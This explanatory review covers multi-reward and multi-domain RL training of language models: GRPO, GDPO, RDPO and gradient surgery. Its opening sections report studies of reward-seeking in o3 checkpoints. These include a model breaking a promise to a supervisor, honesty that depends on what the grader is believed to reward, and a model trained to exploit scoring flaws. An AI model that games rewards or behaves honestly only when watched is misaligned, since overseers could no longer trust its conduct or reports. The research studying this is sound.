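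They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 versions, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in favor of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

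Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
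|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behavior far more than learning that the grader valued results. The early and late checkpoints differed in the same way in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

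This suggests that in a run with several rewards, an honesty reward could produce honest answers only where the model predicts that someone will grade honesty. Højmark and colleagues argue that such behavior might not last when oversight changes. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the run had no honesty or safety reward to interfere with.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the growing gap and found that none accounted for it. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often, but either change should also have widened the gaps between the other authorities. The models' written reasoning differed less. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so someone counting such remarks could have missed the change.

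Training that directly rewards cheating has a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

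None of these experiments tests the prediction about variety, because the o3 checkpoints differ in how long they trained. A direct test would keep compute fixed and change only the number of environments. The Price equation can't be applied directly to this measure of reward-seeking, because the equation needs a score for each response and the gap compares two altered copies of a model. A developer could score responses for explicit reasoning about graders, but would miss any reward-seeking that the model does not put into words.

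### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the effect, done as a project for a course on AI safety research. The project applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and found no increase in reward-seeking.

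The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Højmark and colleagues compared points within one large run at OpenAI, while vigji compared Olmo before and after its RLVR stage. If reward-seeking needs long or varied training to emerge, Olmo's run may have been too short or too narrow. Olmo had also already had preference training, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. For fine-tuning, vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while the o3 experiments changed all of the model's weights.

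A null result is also harder to interpret with this method, because the documents have to change how a model acts, and Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled them in some tests. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader, as they did with gpt-oss-120b, would show whether the method can detect reward-seeking in Olmo. Even then, a null result would cover only beliefs about graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could reinforce about equally, but calls it far from certain that any of them will arise.

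RLVR does seem to affect a related trait in Olmo, which is how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three weeks of additional RLVR. The version with more training mentioned this roughly twice as often. A model can recognize a test without changing its answers to suit the grader, so this finding is compatible with vigji's.

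## Correctness and length rewarded together

Lu and Jiang's models often lost accuracy when also rewarded for brevity. Their covariance rule takes the combined score as given, but how an algorithm computes that score also matters. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with rewards for correctness and length, using GRPO and their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, while GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them. Both methods used the same rewards, data and starting models, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of how the rewards are combined.

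### What GRPO loses by adding first

Suppose a model writes two responses to a question, and two rewards each score them 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, they lie 0.5 from their mean and have a sample standard deviation of 0.7071, so GRPO's advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the standard deviation and the distance from the mean both double, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO therefore reinforces a response that earns both rewards only as strongly as one that earns a single reward.

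| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | Sum of separately normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO does not recover everything that GRPO loses. In the four-response example from the first section, the correct but untidy answer and the wrong but tidy one still both get an advantage of zero, because the two rewards have the same pass rate. The advantages are also zero in a three-response example from Liu and colleagues, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), because the normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages in this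 case.

Advantages get larger as more normalized rewards are added together. GDPO corrects this by subtracting the mean of the sums across all prompts in the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The mean is already zero, because each reward's normalized scores add up to zero within every group, so only the scale changes. If a batch contained just the groups in the first two rows of the table, the standard deviation would be 1.291 and the advantages would become ±0.55 and ±1.10. One group still gets twice the advantage of the other, because both are divided by the same number. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this batch-wise normalization.

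A simpler remedy would be to keep GRPO but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 would then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 would give ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right function, fill in its arguments and follow a required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

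| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Responses in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the reward scales suggest a more specific cause. The division had brought updates from different groups to a similar scale. Without it, a group whose correctness scores differ by several points produces a much larger update than a group whose scores differ only in format, by at most 1.

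### A length limit that models learn first

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each problem. A response received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, learned the length limit first. With both GRPO and GDPO, it reached almost the full length reward in about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

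The researchers then tested the trained models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a long answer could still count as correct. These are the results for the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |

Both methods made the model far more concise but less accurate on AIME, where it had needed long responses most often. On the four other benchmarks, both trained versions were slightly more accurate than the original.

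GDPO's lead on AIME amounts to less than one problem out of 30, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two of the other benchmarks. The evidence is stronger for the 1.5B model, where GDPO was more accurate on all five benchmarks and scored 29.4% on AIME, compared with 23.1% for GRPO.

### Why a smaller length weight changed little

A developer who cares more about accuracy than length would normally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on how many responses exceeded the limit. On AIME, the share changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points for GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 for GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit on AIME. The researchers conclude that a model tends to maximize the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up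 for the difference in difficulty.

GRPO's normalization offers one reason. Suppose every response to a hard problem is wrong, so the responses differ only in their length reward ℓ. With a weight of w, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = w(ℓᵢ − mean of ℓ) / (w · standard deviation of ℓ) = (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

The weight cancels, so a short wrong answer gets the same reinforcement at a weight of 0.25 as at a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives a similar result for rewards in agent training. When one reward accounts for nearly all the variation in a group, its weight drops out of the advantage. Changing the weight has a gradual effect only when the rewards vary by similar amounts.

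This may explain only part of Liu and colleagues' result. Their runs used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all score the same. If the filter checked only correctness, it would have removed groups in which every answer was wrong. But any positive weight on the length reward favors the shorter of two equally correct answers, so even a small weight can teach the model to meet an easy length limit over 500 steps.

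GDPO keeps the weight within each group, but a reward that the model nearly always satisfies can dominate the score of any response that fails it. If 15 of 16 responses pass a reward, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the one failure gets −3.75 and each pass gets 0.25. If only 8 pass, each failure gets about −0.97.

In this invented example, 8 of 16 responses are correct, and the only one over the length limit is correct. The last three columns give GDPO's sums before the batch-wise step.

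| Response | Number | GRPO total, equal weights | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, length weight 0.5 | GDPO, length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 | −2.78 | −0.91 | 0.03 |
| Wrong but short | 8 | 1 | −0.72 | −0.84 | −0.91 |

GRPO gives the long correct answer the same score as the wrong ones, but GDPO scores it much lower. Under GDPO, it stays below the wrong answers when the length weight is halved and rises above them only when the weight falls below about 0.48. Real batches contain many kinds of groups, but this example shows how GDPO could respond weakly to a weight of 0.5 and clearly to 0.25.

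The same arithmetic can also help accuracy. If only one of 16 responses to a hard problem is correct, its correctness score is +3.75, which can outweigh its failure to earn other rewards.

Weights work better when neither reward is close to its maximum. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train models that turn MIDI files into readable music programs. One reward measured how accurately a program reproduced the notes, and another how easy the code was to read. Raising the readability weight made the code more readable and the notes less accurate. Both rewards were graded from 0 to 1 for working programs. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored a little over 0.7 on related measures for one test set, so both rewards probably kept varying within groups.

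It can also be hard to guess which reward will be easier. *SAW* (2026) reports that correctness leveled off quickly during GRPO training on tool calling, while the format reward was still changing.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself. They used a conditioned reward, which is given only if the response also meets another requirement. A response received the length reward only if its answer was correct, so a short wrong answer received nothing.

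This fixes the ranking in the example above. Neither the long correct answer nor the wrong answers earn the length reward, so they differ only in correctness. With equal weights, GDPO gives the long correct answer an advantage of 0.11 and each wrong answer −1.82.

In training, correctness dipped only slightly before it recovered. The table shows how the condition changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B.

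| Benchmark | GRPO, without → with condition | GDPO, without → with condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% → 53.3% | 53.1% → 57.7% |
| AMC | 83.8% → 82.9% | 84.0% → 85.9% |
| MATH | 94.1% → 93.2% | 93.9% → 93.9% |
| Minerva | 53.2% → 53.2% | 53.8% → 53.4% |
| Olympiad | 60.2% → 59.1% | 59.7% → 60.8% |

With GDPO and the condition, the model beat its original AIME score of 55.4%, and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. The looser length limit may explain some of the gain over unconditioned GDPO, but it cannot explain all of it, because the conditioned GRPO run exceeded the limit more often, in 29.2% of responses, and was less accurate. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the condition added 1.4 points with GDPO and almost nothing with GRPO.

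The condition also made the weights more useful. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of long responses under both methods.

Liu and colleagues used a similar condition for code, giving the length reward only when a program passed every test. GDPO's average test pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. After they added a third reward for programs that run without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

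Work on agents also supports making other rewards depend on correctness. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports that adding rewards for individual actions directly to the outcome reward severely degraded the model. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends this dependence when a model exploits a combined score.

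### Discounting rewards that are nearly satisfied

Another remedy keeps the original rewards but reduces the weight of any that the model already satisfies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalize each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then adjust its weight:

new weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and γ controls how strongly the method discounts rewards that are already satisfied. Suppose the whole batch has the same pass rates as the 16 responses in the earlier example. With γ = 0.75, the length weight falls to 0.125 and the correctness weight to 0.59. The long correct answer then gets 0.11 and the wrong answers get −0.54, so the correct answer ranks above them without a condition.

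Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards for correctness and length, running each method two or three times. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
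| Discounted weights, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The discounted version was the only one of seven trained versions with a higher average than the original model. It used more tokens than GDPO, so part of its advantage may come from longer reasoning. In separate mathematics experiments with one run per setting, it was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15. The method also assumes that a reward far from its maximum can still improve, which is false if the reward is noisy or the task is too hard for the model.

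### Removing correlation between rewards

Conditioning one reward on another makes the two overlap. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, a short correct answer earns both rewards and a wrong answer earns neither, so the length reward partly rewards correctness a second time. Bai and colleagues developed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) for LongCat-Flash partly to reduce such double counting. They also criticize GDPO for letting one response dominate a group, as in the example of the single failure.

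RDPO first replaces the step where GDPO divides by the standard deviation. For each reward, it sorts the responses by score, compresses large gaps with a logarithm and maps the results onto a bell curve. An unusually bad response still ranks last, but its score is less extreme.

It then whitens the normalized rewards, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. To do this, it multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a running estimate of their covariance matrix, and adds the results. For two normalized rewards z₁ and z₂ with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the result is:

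whitened sum = (z₁ + z₂) / √(1 + ρ)

In this case, whitening changes only the size of the sum, so the responses keep their order and neither reward gains influence over the other. For LongCat-Flash's tasks with two rewards, whitening would mostly change how much each task counts in the shared batch. It would multiply a task's sums by 0.82 if the two rewards had a correlation of 0.5, and by 1.41 if the correlation were −0.5. The writing task had three rewards, so whitening could change their relative influence.

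Bai and colleagues compared the methods on a smaller model from the same family.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |

RDPO did best on instruction following but worst on creative writing, where all three methods lowered the score. RDPO's two components each improved instruction following on their own, the new normalization to 81.7 and whitening to 81.3. On the full LongCat-Flash model, RDPO raised the creative writing score from 70.6 to 89.0, compared with 82.5 for GRPO. Bai and colleagues did not report a GDPO run at that scale, so it is unclear whether RDPO's additions to GDPO were responsible.

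Whitening can do real damage when the weights differ. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that for two rewards with weights a > b, it gives the lighter one a negative weight whenever:

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, whitening makes the format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. The researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics with these weights and gave the format reward only for correct answers. Early in training, the rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, so whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, and training worked against the requested format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. With GDPO, both rewards rose. Giving a reward only for correct answers, which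 is meant to protect correctness, can therefore cause whitening to reverse that reward. This cannot happen with two equally weighted rewards.

### Tests of GDPO by other groups

Several groups have compared GDPO with GRPO on their own tasks. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a model at Apple to caption images, with graded rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. *QueryAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to recommend search queries to shoppers. Olaleye and colleagues tested tool calling with two, three and four rewards. The rows of the table use different scales, but higher is always better.

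| Task and measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions, correctness and coverage | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Query recommendation, consistency | about 0.06 | about 0.12 |
| Tool calling with two rewards, accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Tool calling with three rewards, accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| Tool calling with four rewards, accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 |

In the captioning test, GRPO left the model below its starting score of 43.3. Wang and colleagues' mathematics results also favor GDPO over GRPO, and they are more persuasive because those researchers were promoting a competing method.

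GDPO had no clear advantage over GRPO in tool calling with two or four rewards. With three, its average was higher, but GRPO's results varied widely between runs. Olaleye and colleagues gave the additional rewards only when a tool call was at least partly correct, so those rewards largely repeated the accuracy signal. Normalizing each reward separately may matter less then than when rewards measure different qualities, as in captioning. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in the book's experiments.

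*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the more general criticism that GDPO is a form of implicit weighting, which lets conflicting preferences interfere through their gradients because GDPO still combines the rewards into one advantage before each update.

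## Mathematics and chat trained in the same batches

GDPO and its alternatives combine several rewards for one response. When a developer trains a model on several domains, by contrast, each response has only its own domain's reward. But the domains share weights, so learning to solve equations can change how the model chats. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu and the University of Alberta, compares mixed training, in which every batch contains both mathematics and chat, with sequential training, which finishes one domain before starting the other. It then tests a way of editing the updates where the domains conflict.

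### Models, rewards and training budgets

The researchers started from two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on example answers. Most of their experiments used mathematics and chat, and some added instruction following.

| Domain | Training prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,523 | 1 for a correct answer in the required format, otherwise 0 |
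| Chat | 7,544 | Score from a reward model |
| Instruction following | 7,930 | Share of the prompt's constraints that the response meets |

A variant of GRPO compared eight responses to each prompt. Because GRPO normalizes scores within each group of responses, the reward model's wider range could not outweigh the correctness reward.

Each run made two passes through the data of every domain it covered. The balanced mixed run drew half of each batch from mathematics and half from chat, and made as many updates as a sequential run. The single-domain runs made only about half as many, so Cai and colleagues also trained single-domain models for four passes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

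| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, two passes | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Mathematics only, four passes | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Chat only, two passes | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat only, four passes | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed, half of each | 58.9 | 38.0 |

The mathematics score is the average accuracy on three tests. The chat score is the average score on three tests graded by AI judges. Scores on one of these, WildBench, range from −100 to 100, while scores on the other two range from 0 to 100, so WildBench can move the average more.

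All three jointly trained models scored 7 to 10 points lower on chat than the chat-only model. The losses in mathematics were much smaller, at most 2.4 points.

### Why the order mattered

The model trained on mathematics first scored 9.6 points lower than the chat-only model. Most of that gap came from AlpacaEval, where it scored 35.4 and the chat-only model scored 57.2. It did slightly better than the chat-only model on creative writing.

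Training on chat first did much less harm to mathematics. Cai and colleagues write that this model fell 1.3 points short of the mathematics-only model, but in their full results it scored 60.4 against 61.3, a gap of 0.9. The model trained on mathematics first scored 60.0, which is 1.3 points short. Even the 0.9-point gap may be noise, because it comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Each model attempted these four times, and the chat-first model succeeded in five fewer of the 120 attempts. It beat the mathematics-only model on the two larger mathematics tests.

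The researchers explain the difference between the two orders with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is higher when a model spreads probability more evenly across possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model that had learned mathematics first began chat training with a narrower range of responses, and its entropy stayed below that of the chat-only model. A model that writes similar replies each time has fewer chances to discover a better kind. Training on chat first gave the model more varied attempts at mathematics. Cai and colleagues conclude that developers should train first on domains that keep entropy high.

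This account fits the Qwen results, but the researchers did not vary entropy independently of training order. They could have trained on mathematics first and added a bonus for high entropy to see whether the chat score recovered.

The Llama results fit less well. Llama scored 31.0 on chat after training on mathematics and then chat, slightly above the 29.2 of a chat-only model. Training on chat and then mathematics reduced its chat score to −0.1. Llama also did much worse overall with chat first, the order the researchers recommend. Its average over all 11 benchmarks, which also cover instruction following and general knowledge, was 21.5 with chat first and 27.9 with mathematics first.

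Adding instruction following as a third stage made order matter more. Qwen scored 59.9 on mathematics after training on chat, mathematics and instruction following in that order, but only 0.9 when mathematics came before chat. The model may have stopped giving answers in a form that the tests could read, since it is unlikely to have lost nearly all its mathematical ability in two short stages. Format also mattered in an earlier experiment, where accuracy dropped sharply during the chat stage if the preceding mathematics stage had rewarded only correctness. A strict format requirement prevented the drop.

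Training order also matters when a rule can check the answers in every domain. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science and logic. The table shows accuracy for their best and worst orders.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
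| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

In runs with only two domains, training on mathematics after science cut science accuracy by 12.9 points, while training on mathematics first raised it by 2.5. But training a domain last does not always preserve its accuracy. Logic lost 7.6 points when it came after science and 5.1 when it came before.

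### Data proportions

A developer can favor a domain in mixed training by giving it a larger share of each batch. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen on batches with 10%, 50% or 90% mathematics. The mathematics score rose with the share of mathematics, while the chat score followed no simple pattern. Even at 90%, the model did worse on mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. The researchers conclude that adjusting the proportions cannot remove the interference.

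A difference in KL penalty could also explain part of this gap. The mixed runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 to keep the model close to its pretrained version, and the mathematics-only run used none. Such a penalty limits how much a model can learn in any domain. A mathematics-only run with the same penalty would show how much of the gap comes from the chat data.

Other researchers have also found that mixed training falls short of single-domain training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained Qwen3-4B on four domains and found clear gaps in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* compared mixed and sequential training on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. In mathematics, the specialist scored 66.8, the mixed model 64.8 and the sequential model 57.7. Mathematics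 came second in the sequence, and most of the loss occurred during the question-answering stage that followed. Briefly training on mathematics again at the end brought the score back to 66.0 and changed the other three scores by less than a point. These were single runs, so the 2-point difference between the specialist and the mixed model is less certain than the 9-point loss in sequential training.

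Joint training does not always cause interference, however. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the mixed model beat the single-domain models in science and logic. The advantage in logic is uncertain, because the logic-only model scored 97.7% in an evaluation logged during training but 88.1% in the final comparison. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference when one model was trained on five domains together, and that model performed about as well as separately trained models merged afterwards.

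### How to tell when two gradients conflict

To explain why mixing hurt, Cai and colleagues looked at gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that objective fastest. If g₁ is the gradient for mathematics and the update moves the weights a small distance η in direction d, the mathematics objective changes by about:

η · (g₁ · d)

The inner product g₁ · d multiplies matching components and adds the results. It is positive if the update helps mathematics and negative if the update harms it. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative, so that a small step along either one lowers the other's objective.

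Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its two objectives are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their inner product is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2, so they conflict. Ordinary mixed training adds them and moves the weights in the direction (−1, 1). The inner product of this sum with g₁ is −1 and with g₂ is 3, so the update improves the second objective and worsens the first.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

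g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²] · g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4 · (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

g₂′ = g₂ − [(g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₁‖²] · g₁ = (−2, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new update is the sum of these, (0.2, 1.4). Its inner products with the original gradients are 0.2 and 1.0, so both objectives improve, although the second improves less than before. If two gradients do not conflict, PCGrad does not change them. With more than two objectives, it repeats the projection for each pair in random order.

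The plain sum of two conflicting gradients can still improve both objectives. For example, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) conflict, but their sum, (0.5, 1), improves both. If the second gradient were three times as long, the angle between the two would stay the same, but the sum would harm the first objective.

| Gradients | Plain sum | Effect on each objective | After PCGrad | Effect on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
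| (1, 0) and (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1, 3 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2, 1.0 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 0.75 | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8, 1.0 |
| (1, 0) and (−1.5, 3) | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5, 9.75 | (0.8, 3.4) | 0.8, 9.0 |

An update along the plain sum of two gradients, g₁ and g₂, harms the first objective when −cos φ is greater than ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖, where φ is the angle between them. Even a mild conflict can therefore harm a domain whose gradient is much smaller than the other's.

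Yu and colleagues add a third factor, curvature, or how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. The inner product accurately predicts the effect of a step only if the slope stays constant throughout it. Where curvature is high, it can overstate the gain for the dominant objective and understate the loss for the other. They argue that conflict does serious damage when it coincides with high curvature and gradients very unequal in size, and they prove that under such conditions PCGrad can beat the plain sum after one step, if the step is large enough.

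PCGrad also stops training when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the projection removes both completely. This happens even if a step would have improved one objective far more than it harmed the other. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the gradients.

### Surgery on one module at a time

Cai and colleagues found frequent conflicts between mathematics and chat during mixed training, but the conflicts varied across the model's modules. These modules include attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The inner product of the mathematics and chat gradients for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its modules. If one module contributes +3 and another −2, the total is +1, and PCGrad applied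 to the whole model leaves the conflict in the second module in place. If the contributions are +1 and −2, the total is −1, and PCGrad changes the gradients in every module, including the first, where there was no conflict.

Modular Gradient Surgery applies PCGrad to each module separately, so it can correct a conflict in one part of the network without changing the parts where the domains agree. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* supports the idea that damage can be local. It identified parts of the network that both mathematics and question answering used but that the two kinds of training had pushed in opposite directions. Undoing a selected 9.8% of the question-answering changes recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy without further training, and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

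Cai and colleagues compared plain mixing with both kinds of surgery, using mathematics and chat data in equal parts. The overall score is the average of all 11 benchmarks.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama, whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama, modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
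| Qwen, whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Modular surgery raised the overall score by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen. Whole-model surgery raised it nearly as much, so most of the gain does not depend on treating modules separately. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Llama's mathematics score fell slightly.

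With instruction following as a third domain, results differed between the models. For Llama, plain mixing scored 27.3 overall, whole-model surgery 30.3 and modular surgery 32.6, which is the clearest evidence for working module by module. For Qwen, modular surgery scored 45.0, only 0.4 points above plain mixing at 44.6, and whole-model surgery scored lowest at 43.0. Cai and colleagues suggest that whole-model surgery is too cautious, because a conflict in a minor module can change the update for the entire network.

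The researchers also left one type of module out of the surgery at a time. Performance in both mathematics and chat dropped sharply when they left out the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, even though these layers contain the fewest parameters.

The gradient surgery took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, or 0.15% of the time. It also needs memory to store each domain's original and edited gradients. By the researchers' formula, two domains and 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each require 64 gigabytes, or 8 gigabytes per processor when split across eight processors.

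### Why some domains have larger gradients

The worked examples show that a large gradient can override a small one. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta et al., Findings of EACL 2026) measured how unequal gradients are in practice. The researchers used GRPO to train three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, drawing prompts from each task with equal probability. One set of runs combined programming, financial questions, competition mathematics and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Another combined three sets of mathematics problems of different difficulty.

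Random variation between responses makes a gradient look longer than it is. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the inner product of the two. The random parts are independent, so they cancel on average and leave the squared length of the true gradient.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. In the mathematics runs, the squared gradient length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks. Arithmetic gradients were therefore up to 5.7 times as long (the square root of 33), which the researchers compare to training arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times higher.

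Tasks with larger gradients did not always have more to learn, so this imbalance might not be useful. Wu and colleagues measured learning gain as the average reward over the steps after a given point minus the average over the same number of steps before it. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the lowest gains, and arithmetic gained the least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training.

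They also trained models with more prompts from tasks with larger gradients, while giving every task at least a 10% chance of being sampled. If gradient size indicated how much a model could learn from a task, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Four varied tasks, equal → by gradient size | Three mathematics tasks, equal → by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% → 50.5% | 63.3% → 64.2% |
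| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% → 46.1% | 55.6% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 60.5% | 69.7% → 66.0% |

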